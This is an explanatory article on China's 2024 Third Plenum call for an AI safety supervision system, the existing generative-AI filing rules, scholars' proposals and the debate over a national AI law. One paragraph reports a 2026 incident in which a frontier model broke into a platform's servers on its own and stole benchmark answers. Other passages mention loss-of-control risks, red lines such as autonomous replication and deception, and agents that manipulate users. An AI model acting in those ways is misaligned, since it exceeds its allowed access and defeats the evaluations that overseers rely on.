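# Guangming Daily on the 2024 Third Plenum's call for an AI safety supervision system

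## The July 2024 decision and the newspaper that interpreted it

In July 2024 the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China (CPC), the roughly 200 officials who lead the ruling party between its congresses, called for an "AI safety supervision system" (人工智能安全监管制度). The call takes up half a sentence in a reform programme of about fifty pages, and the Central Committee did not define the system. This left ministries, regulators and academics to work out what it should contain. The academics published some of their arguments in Guangming Daily (光明日报), a national newspaper owned by the Party and read mainly by scholars and teachers.

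The Third Plenum, the third full meeting of the Central Committee that took office in 2022, took place in Beijing from 15 to 18 July 2024. Third plenums usually deal with economic reform, as the University of Sydney's China Studies Centre notes in *Third Plenum of the 20th Central Committee*; the one in 1978 began the policy of "reform and opening up". The 2024 meeting produced a short communiqué, which does not mention AI, and a much longer reform resolution, which the Party published on 21 July. The resolution ("the Decision") contains the call for an AI safety supervision system.

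### The clause and its neighbours

The call appears in paragraph 51 of the CPC Central Committee's Decision, *中共中央关于进一步全面深化改革 推进中国式现代化的决定* (2024). The sentence reads 加强网络安全体制建设，建立人工智能安全监管制度. The first half is about strengthening the cybersecurity system. The official English version translates the second half as "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". A more literal translation is "establish an AI safety supervision system". Chinese nouns do not mark number, so the plural "systems" is the translators' choice.

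Paragraph 51 is in the Decision's section on national security, under a heading on public security governance. It covers emergency command, disaster prevention and relief, workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biological hazards before AI, which comes last, in the same sentence as cybersecurity. In *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, a digest for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise counted three other mentions of AI in the Decision: as a strategic industry, as a field for international cooperation, and as generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) in a passage on managing the internet and public opinion.

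In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan (2024) considers it important that the last of these is separate from paragraph 51. Sheehan argues that since the Central Committee dealt with generative AI content elsewhere, the AI clause must concern something different, probably large-scale threats to the public on the scale of industrial disasters or epidemics. The inference is fair, but it rests on the order of items in a list, and the official explanations that followed only partly support it.

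### What the Decision binds the state to do

A decision of the CPC Central Committee is an instruction inside the Party. It reaches the whole state because Party members run the ministries, the legislature and the state companies. But it is not law, so no court can fine anyone under paragraph 51. In the closing part of the Decision, the Central Committee made Party committees at every level responsible for carrying out the reforms. Departments must set tasks and timelines, each reform must have a department in charge with defined duties, and inspectors will check progress on the major ones. All the reforms, some 300 measures by Bit Wise's figure, are due by 2029, the eightieth anniversary of the People's Republic.

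In *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision*, NPC Observer, a website that follows the National People's Congress (the national legislature), lists seven laws that the Central Committee named for drafting or revision. They include a Private Sector Promotion Law, a Finance Law and an environmental code, but none concerns AI. Shen Chunyao, who directed the legislature's legal affairs commission, told reporters after the meeting that lawmakers would legislate promptly where a reform needed it, authorise trials where experience was limited, and sometimes adopt a decision first and write the statute later. For most reforms, NPC Observer expected the legislature either to pass general provisions and let other state bodies fill in the details, or to play no part.

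So the legal form stayed open, since a statute, a government regulation or a set of technical standards would each satisfy the wording of paragraph 51. Scholars were already drafting texts of a national AI Law. The decision also left open who the regulator would be, and Sheehan describes several parts of the state competing to lead on AI governance. The Central Committee named no risks. Looking back on the year in *AI Safety in China* (2025), the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI was certain that the government would implement the clause but could not say how.

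### One word for safety and security

Part of the uncertainty about risks comes from the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security", so Chinese writers need not choose between them. To English readers, "AI safety" tends to suggest powerful systems that escape human control or help someone build a weapon, while "AI security" suggests hackers, spies and perhaps censors. Sheehan points out that *anquan* can cover all of this, from the extreme risks to the protection of models against cyberattack and the control of politically sensitive content.

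In paragraph 51, "public security", "workplace safety", "food and drug safety" and "cybersecurity" all translate terms containing *anquan*, and the translators wrote "biosafety and biosecurity" to cover one Chinese term. Concordia AI noticed that they chose "safety" for AI, where translations of some earlier documents had "security". The translators work for a Party body, the Institute of Party History and Literature, whose name appears on the English edition, the CPC Central Committee's *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024). Their choice is therefore some evidence of how the Party wanted foreigners to read the clause. It is weaker evidence about policy, since officials in China work from the Chinese text. Not all Chinese scholars follow the translation. Zhang and Li (2025), two economists at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, used "security" in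 the English title of their article on the clause, *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*.

*Anquan* is also half of the Party's formula "development and security" (发展和安全), which requires officials to pursue economic and technical development and *anquan* together, neither at the expense of the other. The formula leaves open how to weigh the two when they conflict. Xi Jinping placed the AI clause under this formula when he presented the draft Decision to the Third Plenum, but Sheehan reports that policy advisers often quote an older Party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," which favors development.

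### Two official readings

After a plenum the Party publishes study material for its members. Interpret: China's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution* is a partial translation, by a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, of the guide to the Decision. Two publishing houses compiled the original, one under the Party's Propaganda Department and the other under its Organization Department, which manages personnel. Question 97 asks why China needs the system. (The translators have "AI safety" in the question and "AI security" in the first line of the answer, for the same Chinese words.)

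The compilers give three reasons for the supervision system. First, AI is advancing fast and may change employment, unsettle law and social ethics, invade privacy and strain the norms of international relations, so the state should use supervision for "forward-looking prevention" as well as constraint. Second, high-quality growth requires it. The compilers say history holds painful lessons from developing first and governing later, and that China should do both at once and give up growth "at the expense of safety". Third, China wants a leading part in global AI governance, where the United States, the European Union and Britain had already taken action.

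Guangming Daily gives little detail about how the supervision system would work. It mentions unforeseeable risks and possible "loopholes or blind spots" in each disruptive innovation, but it names no regulator, law or test that a model would have to pass. It also doesn't mention the catastrophic risks that Sheehan inferred from the position of the clause. He found clearer support for this reading in a later opinion article in People's Daily, the Central Committee's main newspaper, which urged research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable. The two official publications differ too much to establish which risks the leadership had in mind.

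The second reading came from Zhuang Rongwen, the official with the most direct power over AI companies. He headed the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and generative AI services, and on 12 August 2024 he told the state news agency, Xinhua, what the Decision meant for his field. According to the summary in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, he promised support for domestic large models and computing power, and guidance for the use of AI in different industries. On *anquan*, he said the authorities would develop standards for safety testing and emergency response and would prevent misuse, such as leaks of personal information, fabricated information and violations of intellectual property. Xinhua's English report of the interview, *China sees dynamic generative AI services with 190 models in use* (2024), opens with the sector's growth, citing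 more than 190 registered models with over 600 million registered users.

Testing standards and emergency plans could be used against almost any danger, including those covered in the paragraphs around paragraph 51. Zhuang's examples of misuse are less serious, and the CAC was already policing all of them. As he describes it, the new system looks much like an extension of the existing one.

### The rules already in force

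China's existing AI safety supervision system rested mainly on the 2023 interim measures on generative AI (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*). The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them with six other bodies, including the ministries of public security, science and industry, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or similar content for the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies or universities that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. Article 3 gives development and security equal weight.

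Article 17 imposes the strictest duties. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a phrase from earlier internet rules for services that can shape opinion or bring people together. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, 解 and 赵 (2023), two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, treat these duties as the core of the regime. They also report that two weeks before the measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps built on ChatGPT, telling developers that they lacked the necessary permits.

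Officials and companies call the resulting procedure "filing" (备案), which sounds like posting a form. The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a local guide for companies, and the account by Concordia AI together give the following steps for a public chatbot or image generator:

1. The provider establishes which track it is on. If it only calls a model that another company has already filed, it needs a simpler registration, which local regulators handle.
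2. A provider with its own model puts it through a safety assessment. The test uses a bank of questions on the risks in a technical document that TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published in February 2024: content contrary to "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations and the like.
3. The provider applies to the cyberspace office of its province and gives regulators access to the model before launch, so that they can check its performance themselves.
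4. The provincial office sends the application up to the national CAC. Both must approve.
5. The CAC publishes the service and its filing number on its website.

Algorithm filing is a separate process that requires its own documents, including a self-assessment report on the algorithm's safety. Concordia AI compares the whole arrangement to a licensing regime. Steps 3 and 4 support this comparison because the product cannot lawfully open to the public without approval.

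The number of services that got through rose from 64 by December 2023 to 188 by August 2024 and 302 by December 2024, according to Cui (2025) in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, a China Daily article on a CAC report. MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025) gives the same increase for the year, 238, and separately counts 105 applications that took the simpler route.

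When the Third Plenum met, China already examined generative models before release. But the examination dealt chiefly with a model's output and applied only when a company wanted to offer a service to the public, so a powerful model used internally did not have to pass it. If the Central Committee had public emergencies in mind, the filing process addressed little of that risk.

### Guangming Daily and Guangming Online

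Guangming Daily first appeared in Beijing in June 1949 as the newspaper of the China Democratic League, one of the small parties that accept the CPC's leadership. It is now a central Party newspaper, which the Central Committee sponsors and the Propaganda Department supervises. It has long been aimed at intellectuals, in practice university staff, researchers, schoolteachers and people in the arts, whereas People's Daily addresses officials and the general public.

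Guangming Daily's theory pages carry essays on Party doctrine, philosophy, economics, law and history, mostly by professors and researchers at state institutes, who sign with their names and posts. After a plenum, the editors commission or select essays that explain the new document. An academic with a view on how to regulate AI can present it there as an explanation of what the Central Committee has already decided. Some of these essays do little more than paraphrase the Decision, while others propose an institution or a legal rule that it does not contain. Readers have to compare the two texts to tell which parts of an essay are proposals.

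How far such an article speaks for the Party depends largely on its byline. Chinese newspapers reserve unsigned editorials, and the less authoritative articles by "this newspaper's commentator", for positions the paper takes as an institution. Guangming Daily's most famous article, "Practice is the sole criterion for testing truth", appeared on 11 May 1978 under the byline "special commentator". Hu Fuming, a philosopher at Nanjing University, wrote the first draft, but senior Party figures around Hu Yaobang had it revised and backed its publication, and it helped prepare the reforms that followed that December. An essay under a professor's own name has no such standing. Editors have judged it compatible with the Party line, so it is good evidence of what people may propose in public but not of what the leadership intends to do.

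Even so, these essays may matter more than opinion columns do elsewhere. Sheehan observes that academics in China fill the government's advisory bodies and ministries consult them on drafts, while company executives have less say in public debate than their American counterparts. Some contributors to the theory pages are advisers of this kind, but many are not, so an author's post is a better guide to their likely influence than the fact that the newspaper published them.

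Guangming Online (光明网, gmw.cn), the newspaper's website, reproduces the printed edition, publishes its own commentary and reposts articles from other papers and agencies. An article from the printed Guangming Daily normally carries the issue's date and page number, while a repost gives the original outlet in its source line. A scholar's article on the site may therefore have first appeared in a legal or economic daily, and only the source line shows whether Guangming Daily printed it.

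## How scholars read the call in 2024 and 2025

China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) noted that September that commentators had found few specifics in the Decision, and scholars began to supply their own. A limited search for the clause's exact wording and Guangming Daily's name found no essay on the clause in the newspaper between July 2024 and December 2025. Such essays probably exist, since the newspaper regularly explains plenum documents, but the interpretations below come from academic journals and other Party publications.

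The nearest Guangming Daily article is from 23 June 2024, three weeks before the Third Plenum. Chinascope, a website that translates and summarises Chinese media, has a passage from it in English. The article is about "cultural security" and presents AI as a tool for protecting it, with algorithms that collect material from the internet and social media, analyse how culture spreads and identify risks. According to the article, such systems could handle about 100,000 pieces of sensitive information a day at the end of 2023. The Central Committee's clause is instead about how the state should supervise AI.

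### Zhang and Li's design

Zhang and Li, the economists at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote the fullest academic interpretation of the call. Beijing Normal University's social science journal published it on 25 January 2025, under a heading for articles on the Third Plenum. In the abstract, they give three reasons for building the supervision system: AI's risks make it unavoidable, it would help modernise the way the state governs, and it is an opening move in removing institutional obstacles and releasing new sources of growth. The third reason makes the safety clause partly an economic reform.

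Li Shenglong is an economist and professor at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. In *Building an Artificial Intelligence Governance System with Chinese Characteristics* (2025), he argues that stable, transparent and fair rules give companies the confidence to invest and innovate.

Zhang and Li's design has four parts:

- **Orientation** is the purpose of the system. The state should practise "responsible" supervision, with the aim of helping human society develop.
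- **Mechanisms** are the ways of influencing behaviour. Government administration leads, but Zhang and Li also want to use markets and communities. In writing on governance, markets usually work through prices, contracts and competition (a hospital might refuse to buy an untested diagnostic system), and communities through the shared norms of a profession or a group of developers.
- **Architecture** is the arrangement of the bodies involved. They should collaborate, so that their supervision adds up to a joint force.
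- **Tools** are laws, policies and standards, some of them binding and others only guidance.

As next steps, Zhang and Li want the state to define the scope of supervision, the technical requirements and the principles nobody may breach. They also want more international cooperation and a "1+N" governance system. In Chinese policy-making, "1+N" usually means one general document with several specific ones beneath it. In climate policy, the best-known example, the "1" was a guiding opinion from the Party and the government, so calling for a "1+N" system does not necessarily mean calling for a national AI Law.

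The design is useful mainly as a list of matters to settle. It would fit several quite different systems, including much of the filing regime China already had. The abstract does not name a lead regulator or a test that a model must pass. The joint force and the bottom-line principles would add most to the existing arrangement, but both depend on details missing from the four headings.

### What was wrong with the existing rules

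Li Shenglong quotes the clause in an essay in the twelfth issue of 2025 of *Hongqi Wengao* (Red Flag Manuscript), a theory journal from the publisher of the Party magazine *Qiushi*. He starts with the familiar risks of opaque algorithms, discriminatory models, leaks of personal data, and unclear responsibility when an automated decision goes wrong. He then finds three faults in China's response: the law lags behind the technology, regulators sometimes use the wrong methods, and responsibility is split between departments, local governments and companies.

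*中国人工智能治理体系构建的需求、经验与路径*, an article in Beihang University's social science journal, traces the history behind this complaint. It divides the subject into eras of network law, big-data law and AI law, and describes how institutions responded to each change in technology. It argues that China still governs AI mainly through policy documents combined with laws for particular fields, and that the result is fragmented and slow. Liang Zheng, deputy head of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, makes a similar point about governance worldwide in *中国正在塑造人工智能治理机制* (2025), citing the growing autonomy of large models.

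The complaint about fragmentation is easier to accept than the one about slowness, since seven bodies jointly issued the 2023 interim measures on generative AI. But those measures took effect less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT, which is fast for any government. If China was slow, it was slow on risks other than content.

Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, thinks the trouble lies in how scholars picture the risk. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), he objects that they treat AI as an ordinary social risk and look only at a process and its result. His own metaphor is an AI "Chernobyl", and he adds a stage at each end: who or what creates the risk, and how the result of an accident carries over into the future. From this he derives three sets of rules:

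1. Transparency of algorithms, of data flows and of the interaction between people and machines, because otherwise investigators struggle to establish responsibility after an accident.
2. Prevention, through safety thresholds, planning for the worst case, and redundancy, meaning enough spare capacity that one failure does not bring down the whole system.
3. Blocking the transfer of harm to later generations, under which he includes energy consumption, "ethical debt" and the breakdown of social ties.

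The third set is so broad that it is hard to see which authority could enforce it. The second is more practical and resembles the way engineers regulate reactors and aircraft. The Decision places the clause among industrial accidents and epidemics, and the second set fits that placement better than most of the other proposals do.

### One regulator or several

Like Zhang and Li, Li Shenglong wants several authorities to work together. He proposes a mechanism that spans fields and departments and defines the duties of each. He also proposes "AI security regulation platforms", which would study where the technology is going, analyse the dangers of new developments and publish guidelines periodically. He doesn't mention giving them power to inspect companies or stop products.

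Some legal scholars would spread the work further. Zhang Linghan, lead author of one of the scholars' drafts of an AI Law, has argued in People's Daily and Legal Daily that AI calls for changes across the legal system. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* gives her example of revising the Road Traffic Safety Law to deal with assisted driving. Presumably, traffic authorities would enforce such a provision, and other ministries would enforce similar ones in their own fields.

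Li proposes clarifying each authority's functions, but he does not name a lead department or say whose view prevails when two authorities disagree. For example, a ministry that wants a product on the market and a regulator that wants it held back can both claim to be pursuing development and security. Academics at state institutions may have seen little to gain from backing one ministry against another while the leadership had not chosen.

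Guangming Online reposted a People's Daily article of 1 December 2026, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, by Zhang Hongshi, head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences. He calls for regular consultations on risk, joint supervision by several departments and emergency drills. The drills add something concrete to the earlier proposals, but like earlier writers, he does not name the departments.

### Checks before release or after

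China already examined public generative AI services before launch, and the scholars mostly want to extend those checks to both development and use. Yao Xu of Fudan University calls this "full-cycle governance" in the Fudan Development Institute's *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*. Developers would consider safety from the first stages of research and design, and regulators would vary how strictly they oversee a system once it was in use.

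Li Shenglong wants special laws covering both research and development and application, and he asks companies to disclose ethical problems that arise during development. He recommends evaluations, red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and "value alignment", which means training a model to act on human values. He also wants "dynamic monitoring" after release. But he presents the technical tools as guidance for companies and government departments, and he does not say that a developer whose model did badly under red-teaming would have to stop.

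The best argument for monitoring after release appeared in People's Daily, which ran three expert essays on AI oversight in November 2024. One was about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. According to Concordia AI, the essay identifies three main difficulties: agents may manipulate users' emotions, they may act on the physical world, and many agents together may behave in ways that nobody predicted. Its example of the third is a stock market "flash crash", in which trading programs react to one another's sales and drive prices down within minutes. Each program may be working as designed, so a regulator who tested them one at a time, as the filing process tests models, could pass them all without preventing the crash.

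*加强人工智能监管与治理* (2025), an article in the journal of Beijing University of Technology, adds regulatory sandboxes and a whistleblower system to this debate. A sandbox lets a company try out a product on a limited scale under official supervision before the full rules apply. The whistleblower system deserves more attention than it gets, because a company's own staff may be the only people who know what an unfiled internal model can do.

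### Tiers by use or by capability

Nearly everyone wants stricter rules for more dangerous AI, but it is hard to decide how to measure the danger. A state can sort systems by use, so that a medical tool faces stricter rules than a video game. It can also sort models by capability, on the grounds that a model able to help design a weapon is dangerous whatever it is sold for. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does both by classifying uses by risk and placing extra duties on general-purpose models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

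The Chinese proposals lean towards regulating AI by its use. Yao would vary oversight at deployment, when the use is known. Li Shenglong wants separate standards for different sectors. The Beijing University of Technology article recommends "risk-based" regulation, a term that could cover either method. Zhang Shuhua and Zhang Xiatian, political scientists at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, instead sort the risks of generative AI into five layers in *生成式人工智能的智慧监管* (2025): the inputs to the technology, the technology itself, its content, the industry and wider development. Regulators could use these layers to locate a problem, but not to decide how strict to be.

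Weng's safety thresholds come closest to a test of capability, though his abstract gives no figures for them. By December 2026 Zhang Hongshi was more specific about what each risk level would entail. Under his version of tiered supervision (分类分级), high-risk applications would face safety assessments, testing, continuous monitoring and legal conditions for entering the market. High-risk systems would also keep records for auditors and have a human ready to take over. Low-risk applications would face lighter measures. However, he still wrote mainly about applications and wanted the state to improve the rules for dividing risk into levels, so the dividing line remained unsettled.

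The choice matters most for general-purpose models. If the strictness of supervision depends on how a model is used, a new model with dangerous abilities may count as low-risk until someone uses it for a high-risk purpose. By then, its developer may have released it to millions of people.

### The state, companies and industry bodies

Scholars agree most widely that the state should lead and that companies, industry bodies, researchers and the public should all have duties. Zhang and Li describe this as administrative leadership supported by markets and communities. The Beijing University of Technology article combines "hard law", which courts can enforce, with "soft law" such as codes and guidelines. *Establishing a Multi-Party Co-Governance Pattern to Promote the Safe and Orderly Development* (Science and Technology Daily, September 2025) has the idea in its headline.

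Li Shenglong wants companies to develop their own system of digital rules "under the unified guidance of the government", which differs from self-regulation in the American sense. He also wants companies and research institutes to set up independent ethics bodies, and scientists to assess risks so that policymakers have evidence. The public would join discussions and submit comments. The government should practise "developmental supervision" and remain open and inclusive towards the industry.

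Li calls for a law on liability but does not say how a court should divide the blame among the company that trained a model, the one that built a product on it and the customer who used it. He also does not explain what makes an ethics body independent if the company appoints and pays its members. Zhang Hongshi later goes a little further on liability, assigning companies the main responsibility for safety and asking that duties be assigned down to individual posts.

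### Loss of human control

Li Shenglong treats loss of control as a reason for regulating AI. Immediately after quoting the clause, he warns of "technology spinning out of control and backfiring on humanity". This is good evidence that an author at a Party institution could connect the clause with extreme risks in a Party journal, but weaker evidence that he had worked out how regulation should address them. The warning takes up half a sentence, and he recommends the same remedies for bias and privacy.

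Other articles describe the risks more dramatically but no more specifically. The Beijing University of Technology article says that AI has reached its "Oppenheimer moment" and could lead to a dystopian future. Sandboxes and whistleblowers would offer only modest protection against either. Zhang and Li's abstract refers only to AI security risks in general.

Computer scientists had gone further before the Third Plenum met. According to Sheehan, China's concern with AI safety began in its elite technical community and spread to policy circles. In March 2024 Chinese and foreign scientists meeting in Beijing agreed on five red lines for AI, which Concordia AI lists as autonomous replication, power seeking, help with weapons development, cyberattacks and deception. A regulator could design tests for these behaviours. Li Shenglong's essay, published more than a year later, does not use the list.

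The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, discussed loss of control over AI in several reports in 2024. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a later report from the academy ranked it as a medium-to-low priority for governance, based on a forecast that it was unlikely in the near term.

### Guangming Daily in autumn 2026

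By autumn 2026 Guangming Daily itself was printing essays on human control. On 15 October it published *推动全球人工智能治理制度构建* by Xue Lan, who heads the Tsinghua institute where Liang is deputy. Xue begins with an incident from that July, when a foreign frontier model broke into an open-source platform's servers on its own and stole the answers to a benchmark. For Xue, loss of control was no longer only a forecast. His proposals, however, are international. He says countries should recognise one another's safety evaluations, align their standards and leave the most sensitive questions to talks between the major powers. On China's own system he repeats the official formula of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, meant to keep AI under human control at all times.

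Jiang Yong, a lecturer in Marxism at Nanjing Normal University, defines control differently, as people taking the final decision. In *人工智能治理的伦理意蕴*, which the newspaper printed on 11 September, he argues that they must do so wherever algorithms assist in court judgments, medical diagnosis or the allocation of resources. He adds that ethical principles will not restrain anyone until they become rules that people can apply, check and enforce. Requiring a person to take the final decision, such as a judge signing every ruling, would not have stopped the model in Xue's example.

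People's Daily Online reposted a third article, *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展*, from Guangming Daily on 26 September. It pairs AI with cybersecurity law, much as the Central Committee did in 2024. Xue and Jiang, though, base their essays on Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, so the essays are poor evidence of how the newspaper's contributors understood the clause when it was new.

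## The argument over an AI law, 2023 to 2026

Paragraph 51 of the Decision does not require a statute, but lawyers had reason to want one because of the limits of the rules already in force. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI rank only as departmental rules, as Zhong noted in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), a report for the prosecutors' newspaper. Rules of that rank cannot create a new licence and can add only light penalties, so a supervision system with permits for dangerous models and heavy fines would need higher-ranking legislation. A lawyer also told Zhong that judges could use the measures to determine how much care a company owed, but not as the direct basis for deciding a copyright claim.

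A year before the Third Plenum, China's cabinet, the State Council, had promised a draft AI Law. The plenum gave supporters of a statute a new mandate but no bill, because the Central Committee left AI off its own list of laws to draft.

### What the legislative plans promised

The State Council and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress publish plans of the laws they intend to work on. *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) tracked the plans' wording on AI up to 2024. Concordia AI did the same for 2025, and *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (Chen, 2026) quoted the 2026 plans in Legal Daily.

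| Plan | What it promised on AI |
|---|---|
| State Council, June 2023 | Preparation of a draft AI Law for the legislature |
| Standing Committee, September 2023 (five-year plan) | No AI Law |
| State Council, May 2024 | Preparation of a draft AI Law, as in 2023 |
| State Council, May 2025 | "Advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI" |
| Standing Committee, May 2025 | "Legislative projects" on AI's healthy development |
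| State Council, May 2026 | Faster "comprehensive legislation" on AI's healthy development |
| Standing Committee, May 2026 | Research and drafting, with deliberation as circumstances permit |

The entries for 2023 and 2024 were weak commitments, because a bill that the State Council is "preparing" to submit may never arrive. In 2025 the State Council dropped the bill's title, although its first white paper on national security called for faster AI legislation that same month. In 2026 the State Council revived the idea of a single statute with the word "comprehensive", but paired it with separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. The Standing Committee kept the subject on its reserve list.

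After the Third Plenum, Shen Chunyao mentioned trials and interim decisions, which suited an incremental approach, though he was speaking of reforms in general. Officials were more definite about AI in 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI legislation. On 31 July the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up the AI Law, according to ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the same agency, spoke of "basic, comprehensive" legislation as the main framework for China's AI rules. Qin (2026), in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, reported the speech for the news outlet Caixin and added that China still had no unified national statute on AI. So far as public reports show, no bill had reached the legislature by early December.

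Some provinces and cities have been legislating in the meantime. In *AI立法地方探路* (2026), the state news magazine Liaowang presented their efforts as scouting the way for national rules on AI safety supervision.

### The scholars' drafts

The State Council's 2023 promise prompted academics to draft AI laws of their own. That August, a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a Model Law of 73 articles, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). By May 2024 the group had released version 2.0. Seven universities, including the China University of Political Science and Law, had by then written a rival scholars' draft. None of these texts has legal force.

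Under Article 12 of the Model Law, a National AI Office would be in charge of both developing and managing AI. Existing ministries would keep their responsibilities and cooperate with it. The office would draw up a "negative list" of AI products and services, based on their importance to the economy and society and on the harm that would follow if someone attacked, altered or misused them. Anyone developing or providing a listed item would first need a permit. Applicants would have to be legal entities established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge, and they would need specialist staff, emergency plans and a safety assessment. Products and services not on the list would require only a filing.

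Because the permits cover development, the office could use them to regulate a powerful model that its maker never offers to the public. The 2023 measures do not cover such models. Developers of foundation models, the large general models that other companies build on, would also have to set up a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders.

For serious violations, the office could fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 4 percent of the previous year's revenue. A company that neglected its duties and caused harm would have to pay compensation unless it proved that it was not at fault. This would help victims, who can rarely find out what went wrong inside a model. The draft's article punishing unlicensed development mistakenly cites Article 32, which deals with requests for clarification, instead of Article 24, which contains the ban.

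Version 1.0 encourages open-source communities, in which developers publish models or code for others to use, but it exempts none of them from its duties. The later drafts are more lenient, as two of their main authors explain in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a symposium by Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues in Beihang University's social science journal. Zhou Hui, of the Model Law group, writes that version 2.0 would, on certain conditions, reduce or waive liability for people who provide free, open-source AI. It would also require filing only from providers with more than a certain number of users.

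The rival draft, led by Zhang Linghan, would exempt scientific research and free open-source AI. It concentrates on "critical AI", which covers systems in critical infrastructure, systems that seriously affect people's life, liberty or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of capability. It therefore classifies AI by both use and capability, which most later proposals for the supervision system did not do.

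### A chatbot under both sets of rules

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained its own model and wants to open a chatbot to the public on 1 March. Under the filing rules, it tests the model, submits material such as its keyword lists and test data, and waits for provincial and national regulators to examine the model. If they haven't finished by 1 March, the company can't open the chatbot yet.

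Under version 1.0 of the Model Law, the company would first check whether its chatbot was on the negative list. If it was not, the company would run its own security tests, launch the chatbot on 1 March and file within ten working days, with a self-assessment. The authority would then have 30 working days to issue a filing number, so the public could use the chatbot for about eight weeks before the process ended.

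If the chatbot was on the list, the company would have needed a permit before developing the model. The office would check the papers within ten working days and decide within 45 days of accepting the application, with a possible extension of ten days. A later upgrade that changed the risks would require a new application. Under version 2.0, a company might never have to file for a small chatbot that was not on the list.

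The drafters did not write the list, so for this company the Model Law could be much looser or much stricter than the current rules. Article 39 adds to the uncertainty because it requires safety evaluations under "relevant national regulations". Unless the CAC withdrew its own rules, the company might file under the new law and still have to wait for approval under the old ones.

If the chatbot then spread a damaging falsehood about someone, the Model Law would require the company to prove that it was not at fault. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued guidance that deals with part of this problem without a statute. Cheng (2026), in *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, explains that the judges tie responsibility to control over the risk. A provider need not check every output in advance, but must act once the victim gives notice. If a company refuses without good reason to produce its records,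 the court may accept the other side's claim that the records would count against the company. Developers who give away code modules and disclose the modules' functions and risks may escape liability. Lawyers can therefore no longer argue for an AI Law on the grounds that courts have no guidance on these disputes, although a statute could still set firmer rules.

### The Beihang symposium

The eight contributors hardly argue about whether an AI Law is necessary, although the symposium's title lists both necessity and feasibility as topics. According to the editors, most academics already wanted faster legislation but disagreed over its aims and contents.

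Yang Jianjun, of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, wants safety to be one of the law's basic purposes. He would prohibit systems that rate people's social behaviour or monitor their emotions at work and school. Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue of Beihang object that scholars concentrate on preventing risks and forget innovation, which they consider the law's first aim. They thought the risks had become fairly stable and familiar by the time of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The break-in that Xue Lan described in Guangming Daily shows that this judgement no longer holds.

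Several contributors want to make the law easier to write by putting less into it. Cheng Ying, of the industry ministry's think tank, recommends general provisions and would leave self-driving cars and medical AI to laws for those industries. She reports that companies struggle to tell how the assessment of a large model relates to a separate ethics review, and she wants the law to combine the two. Zheng Zhifeng, of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, would leave out unsettled questions such as who owns data. Such a law would probably pass sooner, but ministries would have to design much of the supervision system.

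Han Xuzhi, of East China University of Political Science and Law, would exclude pure research, free open-source provision, personal or household use, and military AI from the law. He would regulate development only if the product eventually goes to other people. This would spare university laboratories paperwork, but it could also exempt a company that kept a dangerous model for its own use, a gap the filing rules already have.

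### Treating everything as security

Xu and Zhang, legal scholars at Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications, warn against *fan anquanhua* (泛安全化), treating everything as a security matter. They argue that the European Union had less to lose by putting safety first because its own AI industry lags and it mostly buys the technology from abroad. China is trying to catch up with the United States, they say, so it would lose more by being as cautious. Their conclusion cites the Central Committee's clause, but they read it as a call for balance and do not think it gives *anquan* priority.

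They would still borrow much from the EU's AI Act, including risk levels, regulatory sandboxes and a central authority that works with lower-level ones. Their main change is to rate a system's risk in its actual setting and revise the rating over time. A self-driving system might start as high-risk and move to a lower rating as the technology and the roads improve. They also want safety standards to tighten as models become more capable. They recommend common national rules, with separate rules for particular uses beneath them.

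Some of their criticism of the EU is unfair. They fear that the Act's ban on subliminal manipulation could prohibit ordinary recommendations in shopping apps, but the ban applies only where a system materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. They also accuse the EU of overreach for applying its law to foreign companies, but recommend that China's law cover activities abroad that affect Chinese interests. Their argument about fixed ratings is better, since a law that takes years to amend can keep restricting a technology long after it has become safe.

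### One statute or many

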